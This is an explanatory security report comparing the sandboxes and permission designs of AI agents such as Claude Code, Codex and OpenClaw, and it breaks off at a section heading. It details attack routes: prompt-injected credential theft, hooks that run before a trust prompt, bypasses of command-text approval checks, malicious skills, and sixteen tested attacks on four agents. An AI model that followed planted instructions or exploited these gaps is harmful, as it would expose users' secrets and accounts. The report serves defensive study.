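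Anderson's second test for a boundary was that the system must always invoke it. Claude Code's sandbox fails this test because the agent runtime determines for each command whether to apply it. Anthropic acknowledges that a command can run outside the sandbox because of a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's approval. Developers can turn off retries outside the sandbox, and administrators can enforce that setting across a company.

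According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape*, the sandbox itself had a flaw from October 2025 to March 2026 that let code escape, and Anthropic fixed it without publishing a security bulletin at the time.

### What stays readable

The sandbox restricts reading much less than writing and network access. By default, a sandboxed command can read nearly the whole computer, including SSH keys, saved cloud credentials and personal documents. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files to block. Read access is probably this broad for convenience, since compilers, libraries and their settings are scattered across the disk, and commands that can't read the ones they need won't run.

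With these defaults, a secret on the computer is safe only as long as it can't get out. It could get past the network limit if the developer approves a connection to a stranger's server, or if a command runs outside the sandbox. It can also leave through a host already on the allowlist, or in a project file that the developer later publishes. Claude's built-in web tools follow separate permission rules and don't pass through the sandbox. Whatever the agent reads also goes to the company that hosts the model, because the model processes it there.

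Developers can limit what commands read by naming credential files and environment variables to withhold, or by blocking all reads outside the working folders. They can also use masking, which gives the command a placeholder instead of a token. The proxy then inserts the real token into requests to approved hosts, so the command never holds it. For credential files, masking works only on Linux, and the same setting on macOS blocks the file.

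These settings cover shell commands but not Claude's own file-reading tool, which needs a separate rule. According to the University of Vermont guide, users can widen the sandbox's read limits unless someone locks them, but they cannot override an administrator's ban on a path for the file tools.

NVIDIA's red team ranks these protections similarly, listing network limits as mandatory and a ban on reading outside the workspace as only recommended. That order is sensible if a team has time for only one, because a stolen key does little harm until it leaves the machine. But network limits are then the only protection for every secret on the disk, and in Claude Code's ordinary mode one mistaken approval can let data through.

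### A prompt the user pasted in

In Anthropic's February 2026 phishing exercise, nothing stopped Claude Code from reading the employee's cloud credentials or uploading them. A reviewing model can detect when an instruction planted in a web page doesn't match the user's request, but here the instruction was part of the request. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same script would have done the same.

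An approval prompt would have gone to the person who had just been deceived, so the protection had to come from limits on the agent's connections and file access.

With its default settings, Claude Code's sandbox would provide only part of this protection. The command could still read the credentials file. In the ordinary mode, the proxy would stop the upload and prompt the employee to allow the new host, and someone who believed the email might well approve it. In bypass mode, the connection would go through without a prompt.

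To prevent the theft in this case, the sandbox needs a strict allowlist, an option that blocks unknown hosts without prompting. Retries outside the sandbox also have to be off, and the credentials have to be blocked for both commands and the file-reading tool. With those settings, the employee can't approve the theft by mistake.

After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in the company's chat system, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read the chat. Anthropic added a distinctive string to the thread so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

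### Code that ran before the trust prompt

When a developer first opens a project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. The project may contain a settings file that teammates share, and that file can define hooks, which are commands that run automatically, including at startup. Claude Code used to read this file before asking about trust. A developer who downloaded a stranger's project only to review it could therefore end up running the stranger's commands with their own full access.

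Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code running before the user had consented. It fixed each flaw by not reading or running project settings until the user accepts the trust prompt. It advises other builders to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet.

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) describe three flaws they reported over the same period. In July 2025, they found that once a user accepted the trust prompt, a project's hooks ran without further confirmation. The prompt had not made this clear, and Anthropic replaced it with a plainer warning. In September, they found that a project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers, which then started before the user had answered the prompt. Anthropic now keeps those servers from starting until the user approves.

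According to an October report, a project could redirect Claude Code's traffic and send the developer's API key, the credential that identifies an account to Anthropic, to someone else's server before the developer answered the prompt. Such a key can also open files that a team keeps in a shared workspace on Anthropic's service. Since December 2025, Claude Code has made no requests until the developer accepts the prompt.

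In all three cases, the project's own settings determined how far Claude Code trusted it. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026), an entry in the US government's public database of software flaws, describes a variant in which Claude Code relied on an unchecked file inside the project to decide whether the user already trusted the folder. A malicious project could use this to skip the trust prompt and run its hooks immediately. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.84. The sandbox would not have contained the hooks in any of these cases, because hooks run outside it.

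An approval prompt doesn't make a project safe to trust. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) found that both Claude Code and Codex could run code chosen by a trusted project before the user had typed anything. Codex makes users review each hook separately, but the review covers only the hook's definition, not any script it calls, and other project settings can also start programs. Datadog recommends treating the decision to trust a project like running its setup script, and opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials.

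### Files that a host program runs later

A sandboxed agent can also create a file of this kind itself, after the developer has started work. Code editors run many helpers outside the sandbox to find language interpreters, scan the project for changes and load its list of tasks. If a helper runs a file that the agent has written, its code gets the developer's full permissions, even though the agent wrote only where the sandbox allowed and the developer ran nothing by hand.

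Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, reported seven flaws, most of this general kind, in Codex, Gemini CLI, the code editor Cursor and Google's development environment Antigravity. Claude Code was not among these products. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems.

| Class of flaw | Product | What the design allowed | Vendor's response |
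|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox rules that list only what is forbidden | Antigravity | A macOS profile left some routes for running code outside the sandbox | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
| Project files that work as code | Cursor (three flaws) | The editor's helpers or hooks ran content that the agent had written | Cursor fixed all three |
| Project files that work as code | Antigravity | The host ran a task that the agent had defined | Google accepted the report but lowered its severity |
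| Commands approved by name | Codex | A command on the "safe" list could do more than read, depending on its options | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a high-severity bounty |
| Powerful services outside the sandbox | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could send commands to the Docker service | Fixed, according to Pillar |

The first class of flaw violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. A sandbox that allows whatever its rules don't mention is secure only if someone has thought of every route through the operating system. The Docker flaw is the same as the socket problem, but with a sandbox instead of a container.

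Google lowered the severity because an attack would be hard to carry out, since a user would first have to be deceived or trust a project with planted instructions. Developers do this often enough for criminals to rely on it. Datadog Security Labs points to a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded programmers to download and trust malicious projects. Pillar has a commercial interest because it sells a product that monitors for host programs running what agents write, but the vendors' fixes and the bounty are good evidence that most of the flaws were serious.

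Claude Code's sandbox defends against this class by blocking writes to certain paths, even inside the workspace. These are Claude Code's own settings, the list of MCP servers, shell startup files, Git hooks and the settings folders of common editors. Rules that allow writes cannot exempt these paths, so the developer would have to turn off the sandbox's file protection entirely to lift the block.

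NVIDIA gives similar guidance for all agents, with three mandatory controls: limits on outgoing connections, a ban on writes outside the workspace, and a ban on writes to agent configuration files wherever they are. The red team would let users approve some writes outside the workspace case by case, but an agent should never change configuration files, even with approval. Only the user should edit them, by hand. A malicious settings file in a shared project can reach everyone who downloads the project.

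The guidance is also stricter than Claude Code about repeated permission. NVIDIA considers it inadequate to approve an action once and then allow it to repeat, while in Claude Code, approval of a new host normally lasts for the rest of the session.

Like the flawed Antigravity profile, any list of protected files covers only what its makers thought of. It also can't protect a project's build and test scripts, because editing them is part of the agent's job, even though the developer may later run them outside the sandbox. For this reason, NVIDIA recommends putting the whole editor and everything it starts inside the sandbox. Anthropic also offers Claude Code's sandbox software separately, and it can enclose the entire program in a similar way.

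### How Codex does it

Codex has a similar sandbox with some different defaults. The table compares the two, with Claude Code's sandbox turned on and Claude Code in its ordinary permission mode.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| On by default | No | Yes |
| macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | bubblewrap and seccomp, with Landlock as a fallback |
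| Windows without a Linux layer | None | Restricted accounts and firewall rules, or a weaker fallback |
| Reads | Nearly the whole computer | Nearly the whole computer |
| Writes | Workspace and temporary folder | Workspace and temporary folders |
| Network | Asks about each new host | Off, and asks before running a command that needs it |
| Sandbox can't enforce the rules | Runs the command anyway if a component is missing | Refuses rules that it can't enforce |

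Codex's last two defaults are safer than Claude Code's. However, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when a developer turns on network access for commands, that access is unrestricted unless a separate feature, which is off by default, limits it to chosen hosts. Codex also protects fewer files inside the workspace than Claude Code does. It makes three folders read-only, one holding Git's data and two holding settings for the agent. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns developers to treat changes to scripts, build steps and startup files as sensitive, because other tools may later run them outside the sandbox.

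In November 2025, Codex's Linux sandbox used Landlock to limit file access and seccomp to block the network, according to *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025). Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets an ordinary program give up access to files, for itself and for everything it starts afterwards. Its rules can only grant access, which makes it awkward to keep one folder read-only inside a writable workspace, as Codex must do to protect Git's data. Bubblewrap can do this directly. Codex now uses bubblewrap with a seccomp filter by default, and keeps Landlock for some machines where bubblewrap won't work.

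Windows has no ready-made equivalent of Seatbelt or bubblewrap. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* why OpenAI rejected Microsoft's own tools. AppContainer suits applications whose file needs are known in advance, but a coding agent's are not. Windows Sandbox opens a temporary desktop, separate from the developer's project and tools, and isn't available in the Home edition of Windows. A third tool, which ranks programs by how far the system trusts them, would have opened the project folder to every low-ranked program on the machine.

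OpenAI's first version ran commands under the developer's account, but Windows allowed a write only if both the developer and a special identity created for the sandbox had permission. OpenAI gave that identity permission only in the workspace. This worked for files. A firewall rule would have needed an administrator's consent, so for the network the sandbox could only change settings to make common tools fail to connect. A program that opened its own connection could bypass those settings, and Wiesen judged the protection too weak to withstand hostile code.

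The current version needs an administrator's approval once, during setup, and creates two extra Windows accounts to run the agent's commands. A firewall rule blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. The older version remains as a fallback for company computers whose policies forbid this setup, and OpenAI's *Windows* describes it as weaker.

The setup program lets the separate accounts read the developer's profile folder, which holds documents and saved credentials. Windows normally blocks one user from reading another's profile folder, but OpenAI wanted sandboxed commands to read whatever the developer could, so that ordinary tools would keep working. Developers who want stricter limits can write a permission profile, a feature OpenAI labels beta, to deny reads across the disk except for the project and the system files that common tools need.

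## OpenClaw: commands on the host and an optional Docker container

OpenClaw is a free, open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer or a rented server and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. People use it to sort mail, manage calendars and write code, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (late August 2026). Its developer, Peter Steinberger, released it in November 2025 as Clawdbot, then renamed it Moltbot and finally OpenClaw. He announced in February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI. SecurityWeek reports that the project is passing to an OpenClaw Foundation, which OpenAI supports with money and technical help.

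Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mostly work for a developer who has just typed a request. OpenClaw waits for messages around the clock, and some may come from people other than its owner, for instance when the owner adds it to a group chat. It also needs access to more of the owner's accounts. For example, it can't sort mail without access to the mailbox.

### From a chat message to a command

The main part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a program that stays running on the host and holds the chat app connections, settings and credentials. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), a security analysis that covered OpenClaw's code as of February 2026, when a message arrives, the gateway collects the chat history, the agent's skills and the list of permitted tools, then calls a language model.

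Suppose the owner writes on Telegram, "Find last month's electricity bill and tell me the total." The gateway checks that the sender is on the assistant's list of allowed users, then sends the request to the model with the rest of the collected text. The model replies with a tool call, perhaps a command that searches the Documents folder. The gateway checks that the session may use that tool, runs the command and returns the output to the model, which may make further tool calls before it answers. The gateway then posts the answer on Telegram.

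A setting determines whether the command runs directly on the gateway's host, in a sandbox, or on a paired node, which is another device the owner has linked to the gateway.

According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is still off by default after version 2.0, and commands run on the gateway's host without approval prompts. The command that looks for the electricity bill could therefore also read the owner's SSH keys. Claude Code also leaves its sandbox off by default, but it asks before running most commands. Codex has its sandbox on by default.

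The project justifies running commands on the host by describing OpenClaw as a personal assistant for one trusted operator. This makes sense for messages the operator types, but the agent also reads mail and web pages that strangers wrote, and the same model processes them along with the operator's request.

### What the sandbox covers

An owner who turns on sandboxing can apply it to every session or only to "non-main" ones. The main session is the owner's ordinary conversation with the assistant. Group chats and channels count as non-main. The table shows where things run when commands normally run on the gateway's host.

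| What runs | Sandboxing off (default) | Non-main sessions | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands from the main session | Host | Host | Container |
| Commands from a group chat | Host | Container | Container |
| Commands with "elevated" permission | Host | Host | Host |
| The gateway itself | Host | Host | Host |

The middle option protects the host from a stranger in a group chat, but not from an email containing malicious instructions that the owner asks about in the main session. OpenClaw's *Sandbox vs tool policy vs elevated* explains that the elevated permission in the third row deliberately lets commands run outside the sandbox when they need the host.

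According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the container, when enabled, has no network connection by default and does not inherit the host's environment variables. Its system files are read-only, and its programs run as an ordinary user without any of the Linux capabilities that Docker normally leaves them. The container uses a separate folder that OpenClaw creates, and the owner has to choose to share the agent's real workspace, either read-only or with write access. Unlike Claude Code's sandbox, the container covers the file tools as well as shell commands.

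These defaults also make the container inconvenient. To install a package, an agent needs a network connection, writable system files and the root account, so the owner has to loosen three settings for a routine job. By default, all of an agent's sandboxed sessions share one container, so files from one conversation are still there in the next. Owners can give each session its own container instead.

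The gateway runs outside the container, which limits what container settings can achieve. It holds the credentials and chat connections, so a separate setting, the list of permitted tools, determines whether a sandboxed agent can send messages in the owner's name. The gateway also creates the containers by sending commands through the Docker socket, so anyone who takes over the gateway gains Docker's power over the host. OpenClaw's developers describe the sandbox as an imperfect security boundary.

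### Folder settings that went to Docker unchecked

Owners can share additional host folders with the container by listing them in OpenClaw's settings. Before version 2026.2.15, released in February 2026, OpenClaw copied this list straight into the instruction that created the container. If the list included the Docker socket, the container would have gained control of the host. One of the project's own automated tests used the socket as its sample entry, which suggests that the developers had not considered it dangerous.

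OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, rates the problem's severity 7.7 out of 10. The same missing check let a configuration share the host's system folders with the container, put the container on the host's network, or switch off seccomp and AppArmor, another Linux limit on what programs may do.

An attacker first had to influence the configuration or persuade the owner to paste in a bad one. The developers had assumed that all settings came from the owner, but a plugin can also change them, as can an agent with write access to the settings file. Claude Code's early handling of project settings had a similar flaw.

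The repair added a 208-line module that checks each requested folder before it reaches Docker. The module refuses system folders, the Docker socket, and any folder that contains them. Blocking the socket alone would not be enough, because a container given the socket's parent folder could still reach it. OpenClaw also now rejects the dangerous network and filter settings, and its built-in security audit warns about them.

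Researchers at Texas A&M University analysed this fix along with hundreds of others. In their reading, OpenClaw's isolation had relied entirely on Docker's default settings. OpenClaw offered a sandbox but enforced nothing itself, so any configuration could opt out of Docker's protections. They note that the fix added 691 lines and removed six. A line count alone is weak evidence, but the module was new, so there was no earlier check to correct.

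OpenClaw soon repaired two more flaws. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw has a sandbox network isolation bypass* (2026), version 2026.2.23 blocked the host's network but still let a sandbox join another container's network and reach the services there. GCVE's *GHSA-m8v2-6wwh-r4gc* (2026) describes a flaw in the folder check, which version 2026.2.24 fixed. A requested path could appear to lie inside a permitted folder but lead elsewhere, because a folder name in the path was a symbolic link, a pointer to another location. OpenClaw now works out where the path leads and checks that location too.

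### Why a list of forbidden paths is the weaker kind

A complete list of forbidden folders has to include every dangerous location on every operating system, under each of its names. The list in the first repair covered the main system folders, root's own folder and the Docker socket, with separate entries for the names macOS uses. It did not include ordinary users' home folders, which hold SSH keys. Software installed later may also add new sensitive locations. Hardy rejected a list of sensitive files for Tymshare's compiler for the same reason.

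The network flaw shows the same weakness in a list of forbidden options instead of folders. The developers had forbidden the host's network but left another option with a similar effect off the list, so it was still available.

A list of allowed folders follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. If the owner forgets a folder, access to it fails, so the owner notices and adds it. If a programmer forgets an entry on a list of forbidden folders, everything still works, and nobody notices until someone exploits the omission.

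Allowlists have drawbacks too. They annoy people, who respond by allowing something broad, such as the whole home folder. They also depend on correctly working out where a path leads, which went wrong before version 2026.2.24.

OpenClaw now uses both kinds of list. A folder must lie within an allowed area and must not be on the forbidden list of credential and system paths. Owners can turn off the allowed-area check with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously", which leaves them with only the weaker forbidden list. They can't turn off the forbidden list, which is sensible because it catches the worst mistakes of owners who allow too much.

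### 470 advisories in eleven weeks

An advisory is a public notice that describes a security flaw and names the version that fixes it. The Texas A&M researchers sorted 470 advisories filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026 by the part of the program at fault. Four parts account for 356 of the advisories.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Example of a flaw | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
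| Gateway | 121 | A tool call could make it send its access token to an outside address | Only configured addresses |
| Chat channels | 119 | The check on senders accepted names that anyone can adopt | Only permanent account numbers |
| Command policy | 77 | The check misread what a command would do | Refuse commands it can't interpret |
| Container boundary | 39 | Folder settings went to Docker unchecked | Check each path and its parents |

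Of the 39 container advisories, two were rated critical and 14 high. The study's detailed discussion uses smaller totals, such as 35 for the channels, and one of its percentages implies a collection of about 190 advisories. These figures probably come from an earlier stage of the work, so they are better read as examples than as shares of the 470 advisories.

The channel flaws were in how OpenClaw checked its list of allowed senders. An owner who wants only Alice to use the assistant puts "alice" on that list. On Nextcloud Talk, a chat service, every account has a permanent identifier and a display name that its holder can change at will. OpenClaw accepted a match on either, so anyone who took the display name "alice" could give the assistant orders. On Telegram it accepted usernames, which others can claim once their holders give them up. The developers had treated matching by username as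 a feature, and a test in OpenClaw's code checked that it worked. After the repair, the same test checks that OpenClaw blocks senders matched only by username. The project also supplied a tool that replaces the usernames in existing settings with account numbers, so that the repair would not lock out legitimate users.

The researchers found 13 advisories for the same mistake across several chat services. Different people had written the connection to each service, and the connections shared no code for identifying a sender. One shared function, reviewed once, would have prevented all 13.

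Flaws in separate parts could also combine. One flaw leaked the access token, and another let anyone with that token use the gateway to rewrite the rules about which commands need approval. Neither had the top severity rating, but together they led from a tool call to full control of the host. The fixes restricted where the token could be sent and removed the rule-changing commands from that route. The researchers' broader criticism is that each part of OpenClaw checked only its own inputs and trusted the parts around it, so no single check covered a request from start to finish, as Anderson's reference monitor would.

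Some flaws involved attributing text to the wrong author. When one OpenClaw session sent a request to another, the receiving session stored it as though the user had typed it. An attacker who influenced one agent could therefore instruct others with the user's authority. OpenClaw now records the origin of such messages and puts a short label in front of them when the model reads them. The label helps a well-behaved model, but it is still text that the model has to interpret.

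A malicious skill in ClawHub, the public collection of OpenClaw skills, was disguised as a finance tool. Its instructions listed a required helper program, which was malware, and the agent told the user to download it. No check on commands would have stopped this, because OpenClaw could not control what the user did themselves.

### Judging a command by its text

OpenClaw can limit an agent to approved commands and save approvals for later use. It checks the text of a command to determine whether the owner approved it. In late February 2026, the project fixed three ways to bypass this check within three days.

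Each bypass came from a difference between how the check read a command and how the computer ran it. The shell, which interprets typed commands, can join text across lines in a way the check didn't handle. Some programs contain dozens of tools under a single name, so approving the program for one tool approved the others. A rule that banned an option by its full name missed the abbreviation, which the program also accepts. The developers changed the check to refuse commands with such line breaks, look inside the known multi-tool programs, and expand abbreviations before comparing them.

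More repairs of this kind will probably be necessary, because the check has to imitate the shell and every approved program exactly, and an attacker needs only one mismatch. Pillar Security reported a similar flaw in Codex, where a command on the "safe" list could do more than read. The Texas A&M researchers suggest running approved programs directly, without a shell, so that the check has to imitate only the programs.

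Approving commands by their text is useful for catching plain mistakes, such as a deletion in the wrong folder, but even a perfect reading of the text would not control what a command does once it is running. That control requires a sandbox that the kernel enforces.

### Searching the source code for flaws

In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the program around the model, whereas most studies of agent security test the model or the skills. They asked whether static analysis, which searches source code for risky patterns without running it, could have found OpenClaw's published flaws.

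The researchers collected 602 advisories published between 31 January and 15 May 2026. They dropped 130 because they could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw, and another 26 because the change touched no JavaScript or TypeScript, the languages their tools read. Of the remaining 446, they used the 229 published before 1 April to write detection rules and tested the rules once on the 217 published later.

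They ran two widely used analysis tools, Semgrep and CodeQL, first with the tools' standard rules and then with their own additions, together called ClawAudit. They measured recall, the share of known flaws that a tool detects.

| Tool | Standard rules | With ClawAudit's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 21.7% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL | 13.8% | 75.1% |

Semgrep's standard rules did badly because they were written for ordinary web applications. The roughly 2,800 rules found none of the 15 symbolic-link flaws in the full collection, and adding ClawAudit's 47 rules raised the total to 13. A typical new rule flags an operation, such as building a file path from outside input, in a function that never checks where the path leads.

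This high recall overstates how well the tools detect flaws, because the researchers counted a flaw as detected if a tool raised any warning, even an unrelated one, in any file that the fix later changed. They chose this measure because fixes often move code around, so matching by line would miss real detections. Their collection contains no unaffected files, so it can't show how often the rules raise warnings in files without the flaws.

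The scores on older and newer advisories differed by less than four percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that the rules describe general patterns and not particular pieces of OpenClaw's code. That inference is reasonable but limited, because a rule that raised a warning in nearly every file would also score similarly on both sets.

The results were less encouraging on current code. On OpenClaw's complete code as of 5 June 2026, the Semgrep version raised 3,473 warnings and the CodeQL version 3,756. One reviewer checked 25 from each, and only three in each sample matched the pattern their rule was meant to find. All six matches came from narrow rules, and the rules that raised the most warnings produced no matches in the sample. Because the sample was spread across the rules, the share of useful warnings in the full set could be lower than the sample's 12%. A match also doesn't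 prove that the code has a flaw.

Zhang and colleagues present ClawAudit as an aid for auditors who will read its results. A maintainer could run the few narrow rules on every change and the broad ones only during occasional reviews.

Incomplete forbidden lists were among the hardest flaws to find. The best version detected only 8 of the 16 in the collection, even under the generous way of counting. Code with an incomplete list looks the same as code with a complete one, and a tool can't detect a missing entry unless someone has told it to expect that entry. This is another argument for allowed lists, because a reviewer can read one and ask whether each entry belongs there.

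### What advisory counts can and cannot show

OpenClaw published 602 security advisories in three and a half months, nearly six a day. It may be an unusually insecure program, but the number also reflects how many people were looking for flaws. OpenClaw is popular, its code is open to anyone, and the project publishes its flaws. Another product may have a low count because few people have examined it, or because it is closed and the company fixed flaws without telling anyone, as Anthropic did at first with the Claude Code sandbox escape.

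In an account of its own security work, OpenClaw's team counted 109 reports rated critical, of which it had published 14 as advisories and closed 95 as invalid. Some reporters complained that the agent runs commands, which is its purpose. Others described what an attacker could do after obtaining the owner's token.

The team judges these reports against its own trust model, which assumes one trusted operator per installation. That seems reasonable for a personal assistant. But a business where ten employees share one OpenClaw has different trust boundaries, so a report the team closes as expected behaviour could describe a real problem there.

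A count also gives every advisory equal weight. The 13 advisories about changeable names repeat one design mistake, while the unchecked folder settings, which could give access to the whole host, count only once. The counts are better evidence of where OpenClaw's assumptions failed. Fairly consistently, one part of the program accepted an input as the owner's when someone else could have supplied it.

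A commissioned audit gives a somewhat different view, because the auditors choose what to examine. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed OpenClaw with help from AI tools, under a programme run by OpenAI, which also funds the project. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) lists 24 confirmed flaws, two of them high in severity and none critical. By version 2026.8.1, OpenClaw had fixed all the flaws that needed action. Some had familiar causes, such as checking one resource and then acting on another. Others involved timing, such as an agent on a long task keeping a permission after the owner had withdrawn it.

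### OpenClaw on the public internet

Many OpenClaw gateways accept connections from anywhere on the internet. An attacker who takes control of one gets the same access as the agent. Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable* lists SSH keys, browser profiles, password-manager databases and the folder where OpenClaw keeps its keys and passwords. The attacker could also send messages in the owner's name and use websites where the owner is logged in.

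Estimates of the number of exposed OpenClaw instances vary widely. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counted 21,639 on 31 January 2026. In February, the security ratings firm SecurityScorecard found 40,214 on 28,663 internet addresses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. Its first search, by the title of OpenClaw's control page, had found 24,034, and the count rose as the team switched to searching by the page's icon. SecurityScorecard later reported 135,000. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats a figure of more than 500,000 for late March but includes no measurement of its own.

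The best of these measurements is probably Censys's later count of 63,070 instances on 31 March 2026. Censys identifies OpenClaw by how the service responds, which is more reliable than counting computers with the right port open. This method can still miss instances, for example where the owner has closed OpenClaw's usual port but left other services on the machine open. The count predates version 2.0 and eight months of installations and updates, so today's number may be much higher or lower.

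The gateway of an exposed instance may still require a password or token. Of the 40,214 instances in February, SecurityScorecard considered 12,812 open to remote takeover. Thousands of the machines in Censys's March count also ran databases, but an outside scan can't show whether those databases held real data or were empty tests.

Sources disagree about why OpenClaw gateways are exposed to the internet. Techzine reports that OpenClaw listens on all network connections by default. According to Censys and OpenClaw's documentation, it accepts connections only from the same computer by default, and the current version does not allow any wider setting unless the owner has set up authentication. If they are right, most exposed gateways result from someone changing a setting or running OpenClaw in a misconfigured container. The locations fit this explanation, since 45% of the instances SecurityScorecard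 found were on Alibaba's cloud service. The owner of a rented server has to reach it from elsewhere, and opening the gateway to the internet is the quickest way. The project recommends an encrypted SSH connection instead.

Keeping the gateway private does not fully protect it. A flaw that OpenClaw fixed on 29 January 2026 let a malicious link steal the gateway's access token even when the gateway accepted only local connections, because the owner's browser runs on the same computer. Most of the instances that SecurityScorecard found in February were still running older versions. Attackers also search for OpenClaw instances. Between 10 March and 13 April, one of the decoy servers that SANS Internet Storm Center runs to observe attacks recorded 52 probes for AI services, including some for OpenClaw under its earlier names.

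## Four OpenClaw-style agents tested, including hardened versions

OpenClaw's popularity led to many similar assistants, and some of their makers promise better security. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge et al., 2026) tests the same set of attacks on OpenClaw and three alternatives. All four are open-source programs that run on the user's own machine and accept skills written by strangers. The paper leaves out coding agents such as Claude Code, whose makers control the tools and permissions more tightly.

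### Four designs

The researchers sorted these assistants into four groups based on their design and picked the project with the most GitHub stars (users' bookmarks) from each group.

- OpenClaw represents feature-rich assistants, whose developers aim for many abilities and easy use. The researchers kept its default settings, so its sandbox was off.
- IronClaw represents projects that put security first. Its core is written in Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. Most of its tools run as WebAssembly, a program format that can use only the files and connections its host program hands over. Tools that come from an MCP server run outside this sandbox.
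- Nanobot represents minimal agents. Its core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines of code, which makes it easier to review. Its sandbox works only on Linux and is off by default, but the researchers turned it on because the project recommends it.
- NemoClaw, from NVIDIA, represents wrappers. It runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container, while OpenShell, another NVIDIA program, enforces limits from outside. Wrappers appeal to people who want all of an agent's features and doubt that anyone can fix it from within.

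Nanobot therefore had a sandbox in the tests and OpenClaw did not, which probably explains much of the difference between their results.

### The model as an untrusted user

The study maps the parts of an agent to the parts of an operating system.

| Part of an agent | Operating-system counterpart | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | User | Decides what to do, and can be deceived |
| Agent runtime | Kernel | Carries out requests and enforces rules |
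| Tools | System calls | Offer set ways to request an action |
| Skills | Programs | Add abilities |
| Context (the text the model receives) | Memory | Holds what the current task needs |
| Files | Disk storage | Keep data between sessions |
| Gateway | Network | Carries messages in and out |
| Scheduled jobs | Scheduler | Start work at set times |

Li and colleagues compared the model to a processor. Comparing it to a user instead implies that an agent runtime should protect its own files even when the model falls for a trick, as an operating system should when a user does.

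The attacker in the study can send the agent messages or supply a skill, file or website that it will read. The attacker knows the source code and default settings but has no direct access to the host. The researchers assumed that the model could be made to produce any output and that the process for approving new chat contacts worked. They left out the web control page.

In 11 of the 16 attacks, the attacker is someone whose messages the assistant already accepts, and in the other five the attacker wrote a skill. OpenClaw's developers design for one trusted operator, so they could fairly argue that many of the 11 are not flaws. If only the owner can send messages, a request to print the environment variables is an ordinary command. The results apply most directly to an assistant shared by a family or office. They also give some idea of what an instruction planted in an email could achieve,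 because the runtime would carry out the same tool calls.

### Sixteen attacks

The researchers ran each agent in its own virtual machine and restored the machine to a clean copy before every test. They monitored the kernel for the forbidden action, so a false report from the agent could not mislead them. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table gives successful attacks out of those that applied to each agent, since IronClaw and Nanobot lack some of the targeted features.

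| What the attacks tried to do | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the agent run planted commands or downloaded code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Cross from one user or skill to another, or alter memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Reach the agent's code, settings, system prompt or secrets | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Message outsiders or fetch any web address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
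| Erase logs or evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxes did best against the attacks they are meant to stop (third row). Pirch and colleagues attribute the two exceptions to small mistakes. One exposed NemoClaw's system prompt, the standing instructions the runtime gives the model. The other let an attacker change IronClaw's settings, which is more serious because those settings can switch off other protections.

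Every agent failed two tests. One user could obtain another user's data, and an attacker could make the agent message outsiders, although the agents were built to reply to the people who contact them. IronClaw also fetched an arbitrary web address despite a list of permitted addresses for its sandboxed tools. The researchers don't trace the cause, but they warn that limiting one tool achieves little if the agent can use another. NemoClaw, which filters all outgoing traffic, was the only agent to pass the web address test.

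NemoClaw's total looks poor for a hardened product because the wrapper restricts what the agent can reach outside the sandbox, and most of the successful attacks took place inside it. According to NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope*, OpenClaw itself is responsible for prompt-injection defences, tool permissions and rules about who may send messages. The totals also count altering the agent's memory inside NemoClaw the same as taking the owner's SSH keys, though the first does less harm.

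The main tests used an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, only five of the 16 attacks on OpenClaw worked. The researchers had not reworked the attacks to get past the newer model's refusals, partly to save money, so this result may overstate its resistance. In the IronClaw attack on another user's secret, GPT-5.5 read the secret but returned only a censored version. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That is true of IronClaw, but the model clearly mattered for OpenClaw.

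### A file check with no privileges of its own

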